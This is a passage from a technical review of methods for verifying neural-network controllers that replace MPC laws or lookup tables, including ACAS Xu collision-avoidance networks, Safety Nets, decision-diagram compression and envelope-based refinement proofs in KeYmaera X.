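Ordinary training rarely makes the error exactly zero at the target, so the loop usually settles slightly away from the target. Karg and Lucia (2020) correct this in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* by changing only the network's output layer.

Near the target, each ReLU normally stays either on or off, so the hidden layers compute a single affine function Gx + g. The network's output is then W(Gx + g) + b, where W and b are the weights and biases of the output layer. Karg and Lucia look for the smallest change to W and b that achieves

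WG = −K and Wg + b = 0,

where u = −Kx is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal law when no limit is active. This is a small convex problem, and it has a solution whenever G has as many independent rows as there are state variables. The hidden layers stay the same, so the region in which the formula holds does not move.

The modified network equals the LQR law throughout that region. If the MPC does too, the error and its slope are both zero there. But the new output layer also changes the network's output at other states, so engineers have to check the modified network again.

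Karg and Lucia use an MILP to find the range of the network's outputs over a set of states, then add the plant's equations to find the range of the next state. They chain several copies of the network and plant to find the range after several steps. This method doesn't require calculating the error between the two controllers.

Their example has two state variables and a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, followed by two ReLUs that clip the output to the input limits. A one-step check proves that the loop never leaves the set of starting states. A second check proves that after six steps every trajectory is inside a set where the LQR law converges, so the loop converges exactly from every starting state. The printed matrices describe an undamped oscillator, although they call the plant a double integrator, which is a mass pushed along a line. The oscillator is probably easier to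 control because it does not drift away by itself.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) also adjusts the output layer so that the target is a resting point. The network imitates an MPC and has two hidden layers of five neurons. The stability proof uses sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore never negative. The proof establishes a region from which the loop converges.

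### How large the network must be

These methods check a network that someone has already trained. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, calculate in advance how large a network is sufficient. A large enough ReLU network can reproduce the MPC law exactly, but the known constructions grow with the number of pieces. Li and You allow an error of δ instead. For a plant with n state variables and one input with symmetric limits, they choose whole numbers w and h such that

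w²h²·log₃(w + 2) ≥ (524·√n·D·L/δ)ⁿ,

where D is the largest distance from the target to a state in the region and L is the Lipschitz constant of the MPC law. Some network with about 11h layers and a width of roughly 3ⁿ⁺³·w then achieves the required error. The exponent n means that the size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the covering grid.

For a double integrator, the loop tolerates an error of 0.0078. For that error, the theorem specifies a network 666,000 neurons wide and 2,223 layers deep, with about 10¹⁵ parameters. Li and You trained a network with three hidden layers of eight neurons each, which has 177 parameters. They proved that its error is at most 0.0009 by solving MILPs over the pieces of the MPC law. The theorem overestimates the number of parameters needed by a factor of more than five trillion, so engineers would do better to train a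 small network and check its error.

Most of that 0.0009 difference arises because Li and You deliberately moved the training targets slightly inside the input limits, so that small errors could not push the network's output past the limits. The output stays within 0.000015 of the adjusted targets. During training, they minimised a smooth approximation of the largest error rather than the average error.

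Li and You also improve the stability proof. Fabiani and Goulart use a single Lipschitz constant for V, although V is nearly flat close to the target, so their guaranteed neighbourhood shrinks only with the square root of the error. In the small example with ε = 0.01, the guarantee is only that |x| eventually falls to about 0.16, but the true bound is 0.02. Li and You use a slope bound for V that shrinks with the distance from the target, which makes their neighbourhood proportional to the error. For the network with 177 parameters, the guaranteed set shrinks from V ≤ 4.37 to V ≤ 0.63.

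The required accuracy can also depend on the state, because a larger error does less harm far from the target. Li and You vary the accuracy by scaling down the network's output near the target and stretching its input there. In their test on a chain of masses with 12 state variables, where the state had to come within 0.001 of the target, this lowered the right-hand side of their size condition from about 10¹⁰⁴ to 10⁷⁷. No possible network could come close to meeting even the lower figure.

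In simulation, 77,187 parameters were enough for good results. The network with scaling brought the system to rest within 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the target, compared with 9 × 10⁻⁴ for a network of the same size without scaling. However, its largest error was 0.18, compared with 0.008 for the unscaled network. Li and You checked these networks only at 300,000 sampled states, and the scaled network exceeded its permitted error at 0.6% of them, so the theorem does not cover it.

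### Larger networks and nonlinear plants

A network with 60 ReLUs has about 10¹⁸ on/off patterns, and the MPC's constraints multiply that number further. The solver finished in the cases above because it could discard most combinations early, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

Fabiani and Goulart found that the number of state variables had little effect on the computing time, but adding inputs had a larger one. Cases a and b have the same number of state variables, but the extra input in case b raised the time for the largest error from 13 to 225 seconds. In contrast, the computation for a covering grid depends mainly on the number of state variables and hardly at all on the size of the network. An MILP is therefore most useful for a small network that controls a plant with several state variables.

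The certified networks in the 2025 and 2026 papers are no larger than those from 2021. Li and You's network has 24 hidden neurons, and the one in the sum-of-squares example has 10, plus two for clipping. The robot arm's network is far larger, with 5 million parameters.

The encoding also requires a linear or piecewise affine plant. With a nonlinear plant, the optimality conditions of the MPC contain nonlinear terms that an MILP cannot represent exactly. Nor can an MILP exactly represent smooth activation functions such as tanh in the network. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a review, describes a compromise that combines an MILP with a Lipschitz bound to get a conservative error bound. The covering method of Alsmeier and colleagues handles nonlinear plants. Alsmeier and colleagues plan to divide the region into parts with separate Lipschitz constants,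 which would tighten the bound and reduce the amount of data needed.

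## Replacing a lookup table: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system

When the reference controller is a table with finitely many entries, engineers can compare the network with it at every entry without a Lipschitz constant or an MILP. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. Researchers have found encounters in which its networks steer a drone into another aircraft. To show that replacing the table caused these collisions, they would also have to show that the table avoids them.

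### From one table to 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: do nothing, make a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or make a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven variables: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of values on a grid, the table holds a score for each advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

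The scores are computed by dynamic programming, with collisions weighed against disruptive alerts. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Using fewer grid points where scores vary smoothly reduces its size by a factor of 180. The reduced table still has 120 million states and 600 million scores, which take up over 2 GB. Older avionics computers need a representation smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

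Julian and colleagues began with a single network of about 600,000 parameters (2.4 MB). It outputs all five scores, but their order matters more than their exact values. If every score is within ε of the table's, the network's advisory can differ from the table's only where the table's scores for the two advisories are within 2ε of each other. Such near ties are common. A network trained on the ordinary squared error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating any other, which raised the figure to 90–94%. Over the whole grid, this network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of states.

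However, it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 parameters, so all 45 take up roughly 2 MB. Only one has to run for any given state, so the system is slightly faster than the table.

### Similar results in simulation

Julian and colleagues tested the table and several versions of the 45 networks on the same ten million simulated encounters, with varied flight paths and sensor noise. They counted near-collisions, alerts, reversals of an advised turn, and split alerts, where the system announces that the conflict is over and then alerts again.

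| Controller | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, original training | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| With one penalty moved outside the networks | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| With operating adjustments in training as well | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The original version had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a jump in the scores. If the drone has been told to turn, the table penalises "do nothing" whenever the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other if they flew straight on. Far from the intruder, the score for "do nothing" is about zero just outside the region where this penalty applies and −15 or lower inside it. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump, so its score must be wrong by at least 7.5 somewhere near the edge.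 Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output by formula.

The other cause was that the training penalties had widened the gaps between the networks' scores. ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in operation, partly to avoid ending strong turns too early, and the gaps had become too wide for these adjustments to change the advice as intended. Julian and colleagues corrected this by applying the adjustments before working out which advisory was best in each training example.

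The final networks performed about as well as the table, but they did not fail in all the same encounters. Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which only the networks avoid a near-collision. If every encounter counts equally, the table had 1,472 near-collisions and the networks had 1,451, or 21 fewer. So if the networks avoided more than 21 of the table's near-collisions, they must also have had some that the table avoided.

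The table itself therefore does not have a perfect safety record. Dynamic programming finds the advice with the best expected score in a probabilistic model of encounters, but this does not prove that a collision never happens. Even a perfect copy of the table would guarantee only the best expected score in that model.

### Checking the networks' advice

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues went beyond simulation with Reluplex, a formal verification program that can prove that a ReLU network satisfies a property for every input in a range. It searches for an input that meets the property's conditions but violates its conclusion, and the property holds if no such input exists. Katz and colleagues checked ten open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including the rule about an intruder directly ahead.

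The table violates some of these properties. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked all ten on five tables, one for each previous advisory. Four fail on at least one table, and looking up the states where they fail confirmed each violation. These violations do not necessarily contradict the Reluplex proofs, which covered only some of the 45 networks. They do mean that a network can satisfy a handwritten property in a state where it differs from the table, and that a perfect copy of the table would violate some of the properties.

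Boniol and colleagues also compared the advice of five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92–99% of the states where the tables advised doing nothing, but at only 57–70% of those where the tables ordered a turn. An overall average can hide this difference. For example, if the tables advised doing nothing at nine-tenths of the states, agreement rates of 98% and 57% would average 94%.

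The lower figures are far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for turns, although theirs was for the single large network. Boniol and colleagues' five tables have about 450 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the 2018 paper, so the networks may have learned from an earlier version of the tables. Each network was also trained for one value of τ, and Boniol and colleagues do not mention restricting the test states to that value. Without that restriction, the comparison would understate the agreement.

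The rates also do not separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones. Choosing a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts the same as turning towards the intruder. Identifying the dangerous disagreements requires simulating or analysing what happens next.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, including the motion of both aircraft. They started from collisions and worked backwards in time, so they didn't have to follow the vast majority of encounters that end safely.

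They first change the controller slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. The networks then receive only finitely many different inputs, and a computer can run them on each one. The search works as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells. A collision here means that the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cases, counting the possible previous advisories and whether or not the aircraft are closing vertically.
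2. For each case, compute every state one second earlier from which the given advisory would lead into the cell. The turn rate is constant during that second, which makes the equations of motion linear, so the calculation is exact.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states. Discard the states where the networks would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that cell. If one of them is more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, beyond the system's range, it is a possible start for an encounter that ends in a collision.

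Rounding may have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, Bak and Tran make the cells smaller and search again. Repeating this eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe.

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding. Bak and Tran had assumed ideal conditions, so neither sensor errors nor delayed turns could have caused these collisions.

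They then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. With smaller cells, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system avoids every collision when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, for any intruder speed in the system's range. But the official ACAS Xu specification covers speeds only up to 600 knots, about 1,013 ft/s, so nearly all of the proved range is above that limit. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and by using still smaller cells they found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s.

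The rounded system is also much easier to analyse than the original. An earlier method that analysed the networks directly took 227 hours of processor time on a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with fixed speeds. Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same fixed speeds in about one minute.

Random simulation found fewer kinds of collision than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and found an average of 17.07 collisions per batch. Most of them involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. With the aircraft closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had no collisions. In all 300 million simulations, no drone flying faster than 452 ft/s had a collision. The backward search found collisions at 882 ft/s at the same altitude and at 964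 ft/s with the aircraft closing vertically.

### Would the table have collided too?

Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so the collisions they found don't show whether replacing the table introduced the fault. The networks may have copied bad advice that was already in the table, or the table might have avoided the collisions. The four encounters they describe in detail offer some evidence about the cause.

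In one of them, the drone flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, which would point to a limit that the table shares. But by their equations of motion, a steady weak left turn from the same moment would have kept the aircraft more than 2,700 ft apart, so range is not the only problem. Whether the networks introduced the other problem depends on whether the table would have commanded a left turn.

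In another encounter, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s while the drone flies at 114 ft/s. If the drone had flown straight, the intruder would have passed about 4,250 ft away. The networks instead turn the drone into the intruder's path. The table could in principle produce the same error, because it accounts for intruders that may turn as well as those that fly straight.

The encounter with the slowest intruder, at 390 ft/s, looks more like a fault introduced by the network. Near the end of the 159-second encounter, the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees, both of which mean directly behind the drone. At that moment the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a likely cause of the collision. A table can store the same scores at both ends of the range, but an ordinary network's outputs may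 differ there. Supplying the sine and cosine of the angle instead would remove the jump.

In the remaining encounter, the drone flies at 964 ft/s and the aircraft end up 498.5 ft apart, just inside the 500 ft limit. Bak and Tran think the drone could have avoided the collision by ending its right turn a few seconds earlier. A very small difference between the table and the networks could have determined the outcome.

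Anyone with the right version of the table could replay these four encounters with a few hundred lookups. Bak and Tran's search could also be adapted to the table, since it requires only the controller's advisory in each cell. Until someone compares the two controllers in this way, these collisions prove that the networks are unsafe, but not that replacing the table caused the problem.

### Storing a correction for every error

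Engineers who only need to reproduce a table can check the network at every grid point and add a table of exceptions that overrides it wherever it is wrong, as Majumdar and colleagues did for their automatically synthesised controllers.

The original table used by Majumdar and colleagues usually lists several valid inputs for each cell. Averaging these inputs could produce an invalid one, just as averaging several good MPC solutions can. They instead train a network that gives every possible input a score, and they count its output as correct if the highest-scoring input is any of the valid ones. The network can then select similar inputs in neighbouring cells, which is a simpler function to learn.

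The guarantee carries over because the corrected controller chooses a valid input in every cell. Every path that the new loop can take is therefore also a possible path under the original table, and the original proof covers all of those. The network doesn't have to be close to any particular reference input. The results for four car models were as follows:

| State variables | Original table | Network | Cells where the network is wrong |
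|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 275 MB | 1.2 MB | 0.002% |
| 3 | 465 MB | 1.1 MB | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2.2 GB | 1.4 MB | 3.6% |
| 5 | 47 GB | 1.5 MB | 0.5% |

The network sizes do not include the exceptions, which can take up much more space than the network. For the car with five state variables, listing in the original format every valid input for 0.45% of the cells would take roughly 210 MB. Storing one valid input per cell would still preserve the guarantee and take far less space.

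For aircraft collision avoidance, this combination of a network and a table of exceptions is called a Safety Net. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two of them for simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises on horizontal turns and has 40 networks. VCAS advises on climbing and descending and has nine. (Teuber and colleagues have checked networks for vertical avoidance against a control envelope instead.)

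| System | Grid states | Agreement before correction | Networks | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

With the exceptions included, both systems agree with their tables at every grid point. Training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues could train on every grid state, without holding any back for testing, because the finished system never has to generalise to a new grid state. They also trained the networks to predict only the best advisory instead of all the scores, which reduced the median share of exceptions at least tenfold in the smaller VCAS networks.

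Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But the full table covers far more states and stores scores as well as advice. Tables storing only the advice for the simplified systems, at one byte per state, would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, and both would be smaller than the Safety Nets that replace them.

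For VCAS, the problem is mainly that the software uses about 280 bytes to store each exception. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the whole system to 20 MiB. For HCAS, networks of this size would take up more space than the plain table even if they made no errors. The method may save more space on a full-scale system, but the number of exceptions would grow with the number of states, and a more complicated table would probably need larger networks.

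### Between the grid points

A real aircraft's state almost never falls exactly on a grid point. Matching the table at every grid point therefore doesn't guarantee the network's output between them, just as matching any other finite set of samples wouldn't. This gap can be closed either by checking the network on the whole region around each grid point or by rounding the state to a grid point before the network runs.

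Damour, De Grancey and colleagues took the first route in an earlier Safety Net, built in 2021 for horizontal ACAS Xu advisories, as Christensen and colleagues describe. They divided the state space into boxes, using the table's grid values as boundaries. For each box, a verification program computed which advisories the network could issue anywhere inside and compared them with the table's. If the program could not prove them consistent, the box went into the table of exceptions.

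They started with DeepPoly, a fast program that overestimates the range of a network's outputs, and used slower exact solvers on the boxes it left undecided. Even so, they covered only encounters with τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which gave 304,000 boxes. In the two best versions, the networks took up about 122 and 218 MB and the exceptions less than 0.2 MB. Checking only grid points takes one network run per point, so Christensen and colleagues could cover all values of τ.

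Rounding is simpler. In the small example, the network with the narrow spike matches u = −0.7x at 40 grid states but outputs −0.03 at x = 0.9, which sends the state past its limit. If the controller rounds x to the nearest grid state before running the network, the network receives only inputs where it matches u = −0.7x, so the spike never affects its output. At x = 0.9, the network receives either 0.875 or 0.925, and the next state is below 0.47.

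Every state between −1 and 1 is within 0.025 of a grid state, so the output differs from −0.7x by at most 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175. The loop is safe because it tolerates an error of 0.5. This bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the reference law but not for the network.

Sometimes even the reference law's constant is unnecessary. Majumdar and colleagues' synthesis method accepts an input for a cell only after accounting for every state in that cell and every disturbance. The stored input therefore works throughout the cell, so a controller that rounds the state to the cell's centre keeps the full guarantee, provided the grid model is correct.

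The effect of rounding depends on how the original ACAS Xu system reads its table. Julian and colleagues state that it uses the scores at the nearest grid point. If so, a rounded network that matches the table at every grid point gives the same advice as the original everywhere. Christensen and colleagues say that the original interpolates between neighbouring grid points, and they treat rounding as a deliberate departure from it. If the original does interpolate, its advice can change inside a cell, and the rounded network can differ from it there.

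Rounding also removes the smoothness that Julian and colleagues believe helped their networks outperform the table in some encounters. However, it lets engineers analyse the controller cell by cell, whatever the size or type of the network. Bak and Tran's safety proof uses this kind of analysis, but it applies to a real aircraft only if the deployed software includes the same rounding.

Matching the table exactly doesn't prove that the aircraft never collide, because the ACAS Xu table, unlike Majumdar and colleagues' tables, comes with no proof about the closed loop. Christensen and colleagues treat their table as the specification and argue that matching it exactly would satisfy several European certification objectives. If the table gives dangerous advice in some state, a Safety Net repeats that advice.

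### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables without approximation, using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, in which identical parts appear only once.

For example, suppose a table divides the distance to the intruder into eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 in binary, and the advice is "turn" in cells 0 to 5 and "do nothing" in cells 6 and 7. If the first bit is 0, the cell is between 0 and 3, so the advice is "turn". If the first bit is 1, the advice is "turn" when the second bit is 0 (cells 4 and 5) and "do nothing" when it is 1 (cells 6 and 7). The third bit is never needed, so checking at most two bits replaces a table of eight entries. This method suits ACAS Xu because large connected regions of its state space share the same advice.

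ACAS Xu has a separate diagram for each value of the previous advisory, and each diagram uses 30 bits for the other six variables. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values with a Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers always differ by a single bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes one bit in a Gray code (010 to 110) but all three in ordinary binary (011 to 100). Neighbouring states then tend to share more of the diagram. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size, and letting the software rearrange them cut the diagram for one table from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

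Each original table takes up 944 MB, and its diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB. The diagrams are smaller partly because they store only the advice, not the scores. A plain table of advice with one byte per state would take up about 90 MB, and the diagrams are roughly 30 to 50 times smaller than that. All five diagrams together take up about 12 MB, compared with about 2.4 MB for the 45 networks. Both are far below the limit of about 120 MB that led Julian and colleagues to use networks.

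The diagrams were also faster than the networks on average. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took 0.45 µs per query and the networks took 1.58 µs. On one small embedded board, the diagrams took 7 µs and the networks took 514 µs. Boniol and colleagues checked the generated program against every entry of the tables and found no differences.

The diagrams also make it easy to check properties of the advice. To check a property, one intersects the diagram of all states that meet its conditions with the diagram of states where the advice breaks the rule. If the intersection is empty, the property holds throughout the table. Otherwise, the intersection contains every counterexample. Boniol and colleagues used this method to find the four properties that the tables violate. Like Reluplex, the method proves only open-loop properties.

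The main drawback is losing the scores. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each one before choosing an advisory. It also averages the scores over several possible states when its sensor readings are uncertain. A controller that stores only the best advisory can do neither, and neither can Christensen and colleagues' networks. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. Julian and colleagues' networks do output scores, and in a simulation with ten aircraft they kept every pair at least 5,564 ft apart.

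Decision diagrams also depend on regularities in the table, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that the diagrams can still become unmanageably large as state variables are added. In their experiments, the networks stayed at around 1 MB, but the share of exceptions was hard to predict. But for a horizontal system that handles one intruder at a time, the diagrams reproduce the ACAS Xu table exactly and fit on the intended hardware, so there is little reason to accept a network's errors.

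## Proving that the network chooses only permitted actions

Most of the methods so far limit how much the network can differ from the reference controller. Such a limit is sufficient for safety when the reference loop has enough margin, but it isn't necessary. In the small example, the control envelope from the opening section permits any input between −1 − 1.2x and 1 − 1.2x, which keeps the next state between −1 and 1. A network that outputs u = −1.2x − 0.9 is safe because the next state is always −0.9. Its output differs from the reference law u = −0.7x by an amount that grows from 0.4 at x = −1 to 1.4 at x = 1, although the loop tolerates arbitrary errors only up to 0.5.

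The logical relation between the network and the envelope is *refinement*. As Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) explain in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, one program refines another if every state it can reach is also reachable with the other. From x = 0.5, for example, the envelope can reach any next state between −1 and 1, including −0.9, the state the network reaches. If the envelope can reach only safe states, then any network that refines it can also reach only safe states.

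### From a proved envelope to a check on the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call their method for proving refinement VerSAILLE. It uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine separate decisions with continuous motion, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for that logic. The method has four steps:

1. Write a model in which the controller picks any permitted action, the plant moves for at most T seconds, and the two repeat any number of times.
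2. Prove in KeYmaera X that this loop is always safe. The proof uses an invariant, which is a formula that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after each round, whichever permitted action the controller picks.
3. Derive a formula that is true only if the envelope permits a given action in a given state. A technique called ModelPlex produces this formula along with a proof that it is correct.
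4. Search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. If no such state exists, the network is safe.

In the small example, the invariant is |x| ≤ 1 and the formula for permitted actions is |1.2x + u| ≤ 1.

The last step checks only the network's inputs and outputs, yet it proves safety for unlimited time by induction. The invariant holds at the start. Whenever it holds, the network's action is permitted (step 4), and every permitted action leads to a state where the invariant holds again (step 2). The network check omits the plant's motion because the envelope proof already covers it.

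The check can skip states outside the invariant, because the loop never reaches them and it doesn't matter if the network would choose a forbidden action there. Engineers can also limit the check to the range of states on which they trained the network, but then the guarantee covers only runs that stay in that range.

### Car following with braking numbers

Teuber and colleagues illustrate the method with the adaptive cruise control envelope from the opening section. In their model, the car in front drives at a constant speed. Let g be the gap, c the closing speed and B the strongest braking available. Full braking uses up c²/(2B) of the gap before the cars stop getting closer, so the invariant is

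g > 0 and g ≥ c²/(2B).

Suppose B is 5 m/s², the controller acts once a second, the gap is 50 m and the closing speed is 20 m/s. Full braking needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, which is less than the gap, so the invariant holds. The envelope permits weaker braking only if full braking would still be enough one second later.

| Braking now | Gap after 1 s | Closing speed after 1 s | Gap needed for full braking | Permitted? |
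|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | yes |
| 2.4 m/s² | 31.2 m | 17.6 m/s | 31.0 m | yes |
| 2.3 m/s² | 31.15 m | 17.7 m/s | 31.3 m | no |
| none | 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | no |

If the reference controller brakes at 2.4 m/s², a network that brakes at 2.3 m/s² fails the check even though it imitates the controller much more closely than a network that brakes at 5 m/s², which passes. The full envelope also has a condition for cases where the gap stops shrinking before the next decision, because the smallest gap then occurs partway through the interval.

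Teuber and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error instead of imitation. The larger network had four layers of 64 ReLUs. It chose unsafe actions at about 3% of its inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes in simulation. In one case, it made the wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. B is 100 in their units, so full braking would have needed a gap of only about 3.1 to avoid a crash.

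They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, it passed the check everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds, where they suggest emergency braking as a backup. The check took about two minutes. They also tried four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time. Only one produced a proof, which took 711 seconds and covered 0.1 seconds of driving from 0.009% of the states.

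### Checking conditions that contain squares

The braking condition contains the square of the speed, whereas most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a procedure called Mosaic, which breaks the problem into pieces that a linear verifier can handle:

1. *Enclose each curve between straight lines.* With B = 5, the gap needed at closing speed c is c²/10. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, this curve lies below the line 3c − 20 and above the line 3c − 22.5.
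2. *Divide the inputs into regions.* Within each region, the same linear conditions on the input hold. Mosaic collects all the forbidden outputs for a region and gives them to the verifier together, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network on the same inputs repeatedly.
3. *Check each reported violation exactly.* Suppose an action leads to a closing speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 24 m. The upper line requires 25 m, but the curve requires only 22.5 m, so the violation is a false alarm.

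The exact check is manageable because a ReLU network reduces to a single affine formula in a region around any violation. A solver for nonlinear arithmetic can use this formula in place of the whole network, so the only variables left are the few inputs. For the larger car network, this step eliminated 1,889 false alarms. It also makes the procedure complete as well as sound, meaning that the procedure verifies every network that satisfies the condition and reports only real violations.

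Grouping the conditions by input region also saves a lot of computation. For one of the aircraft networks described next, the conditions could combine in up to 39 trillion ways, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries. Six general-purpose solvers failed to produce an answer even for the car network. In the worst case, Mosaic's running time still doubles with each additional ReLU.

### Vertical collision avoidance

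The most demanding test used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLU neurons, or 270 in total. A collision here means two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues, who had proved them safe in the same logic.

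They assumed the other aircraft was in level flight and checked every state in the invariant with a height difference of up to 8,000 ft, a vertical speed of up to 100 ft/s and 6 to 40 seconds before a collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
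| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network changed the advisory from climb to descend, and the aircraft collided six seconds later. Another advisory would have prevented the collision. The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because the regions differ in size.

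The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms. The two safe results are also narrow. The system switches networks when the advisory changes, so the networks are still unsafe in combination. A less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for both networks that had been proved safe. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network could pass even if it gives that advisory when there is danger.

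As with the horizontal ACAS Xu networks, these failures don't show that replacing the table caused the problem. Jeannin and colleagues had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, so even a perfect copy of it could fail.

### Where envelopes come from

VerSAILLE starts from a proved envelope, and writing one by hand takes expertise. *CESAR* (2023) describes how to synthesise envelopes automatically. For a train that must stop before the end of its track, for example, the synthesised envelope always permits braking but permits acceleration only when enough track remains.

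*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) computes envelopes with fast numerical reachability tools. These tools are not formally verified, and rounding errors could invalidate their results. The software therefore also returns a compact certificate that one set lies inside another, and KeYmaera X can check this certificate quickly. An error in the software could make the proof fail, but it couldn't make KeYmaera X accept an unsafe envelope.

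For some plants, the condition on the network turns out to be linear, so a standard verifier is enough. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, study a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. If c is the current concentration in the blood, the network must choose a dose that satisfies

c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ safe limit.

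The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output. Doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next is given, so the contribution of earlier doses only falls after each decision. The total therefore stays within the limit however many doses follow. Sirman and colleagues prove this in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

However, Rocq accepts the network verifier's result as an axiom without checking it. The formula for the total counts only doses given by the controller, so after the first dose it leaves out any drug that was in the blood at the start. Within 1% of the limit, the specification requires only that the dose be below a small threshold, which could allow a slight excess.

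### What the envelope doesn't guarantee

An envelope guarantees only the properties proved for it. A car that always brakes as hard as possible satisfies the car-following envelope, but would waste energy and make its passengers uncomfortable. A network that never gives vancomycin satisfies the dosing condition, but leaves the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

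Safety and reaching a goal need separate proofs. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) gives the example of a car that must reach a destination without driving past it. The car can stay safe by never leaving the start, or reach the destination unsafely by accelerating all the way. In the small example, the network that sends every state to −0.9 stays within the limits but never approaches zero, so stability is lost. If the reference controller was comfortable, efficient or stable, engineers have to establish those properties separately for the network.

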